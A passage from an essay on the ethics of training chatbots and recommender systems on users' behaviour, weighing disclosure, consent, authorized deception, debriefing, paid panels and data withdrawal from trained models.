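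This is hard to apply to chatbots because their norms are still unsettled. Some people use a chatbot like a search engine, while others confide in it as they would in a friend. Norms also change with practice, so if every company trained on conversations for ten years without telling users, users might come to expect it. Nissenbaum's answer is to ask whether a practice serves the purposes of the setting. People go to a counsellor to speak freely, so if training on private confessions makes them hold back, it damages that purpose even if everyone has got used to it.

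### When disclosure is not enough

Telling people without asking for their consent is honest but leaves the decision to the company. That seems acceptable when the information is not sensitive, the use fits the setting, and users who object can easily go elsewhere. A music app that learns from skipped songs may only need to say so. A chatbot that learns from people's health worries should also ask for their consent, because a person who needs help may not feel able to leave.

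Meta's recording programme shows that disclosure can achieve little by itself. The company told its employees about the recording, so it did not exploit their ignorance, and Toohey reports that it assured them it would not use the data for any other purpose. But the announcement gave them no way to refuse, and the assurance did not keep the data safe.

Asking employees for consent would not have solved the problem either, because an employee who fears for her job may agree just to look cooperative. An employer could reduce the pressure by letting staff refuse without giving a reason and by hiding refusals from their managers. It could also negotiate with elected staff representatives, who are harder to intimidate than one employee. But an agreement that suits most staff may bind a minority who object.

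One employee's consent also can't cover everybody on her screen. If she agrees to screenshots, the system may capture a message from a colleague who has refused. Knodel and colleagues list group consent among the difficulties with AI features in encrypted messaging. They recommend that such features generally stay off until people opt in, and say companies have to manage consent over time instead of collecting it once. Where staff can't realistically refuse, an employer has to rely more on limits that apply whatever they agree to, such as never recording private messages.

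### Middle courses

A company can tell people more about how it learns from their behaviour without describing every signal, and several ways of doing this still protect some of the data.

| Approach | What people know | Effect on the data | What people can decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General notice | The company learns from how they use the product | Small, unless they become more guarded overall | Whether to stay, but not which signals to accept |
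| Advance consent to an undisclosed signal | The company is withholding something until a certain date | Some may guess at the signal, and others will refuse | Whether they accept not knowing |
| Explanation afterwards | Everything, once the company has the data | None at first, but later data come from informed people | Whether to withdraw data, but not whether to take part |
| Paid, informed panel | Everything from the start | Members may differ from other users and act differently | Whether to take part at all |

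A general notice, such as "Our models learn from how you use this chatbot, not only from what you write", corrects the most important false belief with little downside. A user who reads it doesn't know which behaviour to change, so she is less likely to distort any particular signal. But she also can't object to a signal she would find intrusive, and the notice would mislead her if she took it to mean clicks when the company was analysing her facial expressions.

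The idea of asking people to consent in advance to something undisclosed comes from medical and psychological research, where Miller and colleagues call it "authorized deception". Volunteers read that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed part of the study, that an independent committee has checked the description of the main risks, and that they will learn the truth at the end. A company would not need to misdescribe anything. It could tell volunteers that it is learning from one kind of behaviour and will not say which until March.

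Such warnings might themselves change behaviour. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises the objection that participants will try to guess what the researchers are hiding, with unpredictable results. Miller and colleagues cite two early experiments that found no effect. In one, students waited for electric shocks that never came, and those who had read that psychologists occasionally deceive people were just as anxious as the rest. In the other, 68 students judged who was responsible in a rape case, half of them after reading that the researchers might misinform them.

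These results are only mildly reassuring. The second experiment had 34 students in each group, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. The effects of training awareness in the ultimatum game were smaller than that. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that psychology students may suspect deception even without a warning.

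Um thinks this kind of consent is too vague and suggests two improvements. The first is for researchers to name the area in which they may deceive people. Poker players, for example, accept that others will bluff about their cards, but not that they will hide an ace in a sleeve. A company could similarly promise that its undisclosed signal comes from the text of the conversation and not from the user's voice, face or other apps. The second is to list the possibilities, as when researchers tell patients that a pill may be either a drug or sugar. The company could list five signals and say that it is learning from two of them. A user who strongly objects to any of the five could then decline.

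A company might think it unnecessary to ask users because most would not mind. Ethics boards sometimes reason similarly. BYU IRB's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure*, a university's guidance for researchers, asks whether the missing information would affect people's willingness to take part in a way that creates undue harm or unfairness. Um objects that a researcher can't answer for one participant by citing what most people would accept. If many users refuse when asked, their refusals create a problem for the data, but they are also evidence that the company should not have assumed agreement.

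Explaining everything afterwards gives the company one set of data from people who did not know. It can't easily repeat this with the same users, who may keep behaving differently once they find out. The explanation also comes too late to respect their choice. Um points out that people can withdraw their data or forgive the researcher, but can no longer decline to take part. Planning to apologise doesn't help much either, because someone who plans an apology before acting has already decided to act. Withdrawals can also skew the data, since the people who withdraw may differ from those who stay. The company could measure this effect before deleting the records, but only by using the data of people who had just refused.

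A paid panel respects people's choices best. Its members know which signals count and can tell the company what they meant by them. If they report that 40% of the questions they rephrased were unclear the first time, engineers learn something they could not have learned from logs alone. Paying 1,000 people £10 a week comes to £520,000 a year, which is manageable for a large company. But panel members may be poorer, more patient or more interested in technology than other users, and they may show more care than they would in private. A company can reduce these problems by recruiting widely and keeping people on the panel long enough for the novelty to fade.

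Users could also help to decide which of these approaches a company takes. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*, a 2025 article about experiments on social media, argues for involving them in such questions. Straub, in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, reports that nearly 40% of users value transparency most in these experiments. This is more than chose any other factor, including the purpose of the research, though a majority still put something other than transparency first.

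For most products, a company could probably learn most of what it needs by giving everyone a general notice and using an informed panel. It could reserve advance consent for the occasional test in which naming the signal would ruin the result.

### Withdrawal from a trained model

Before training, a company can easily honour a user's right to withdraw by deleting her records. After training, her behaviour, along with everyone else's, has slightly changed a very large number of parameters, so the company can't remove her influence by deleting a separate part of the model.

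The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without her data, which can be extremely expensive. A company can lower the cost by saving copies of the model during training and restarting from the last one saved before her data was used. Engineers have also developed methods meant to remove the influence of particular records without retraining, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains. Removing her influence is also harder when a recommender updates every day, because her clicks changed Tuesday's model, which affected what other people saw, and their responses trained Wednesday's model.

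In practice, withdrawal often means that the company deletes the user's records and leaves them out of future models, while the current model keeps what it has learned from them. This helps if the company replaces its models often, but a company that offers only this should say so. It could do better by telling users each month which signals it had collected, then waiting another month before training on them, so that the model would never be trained on signals from anyone who withdrew in time.
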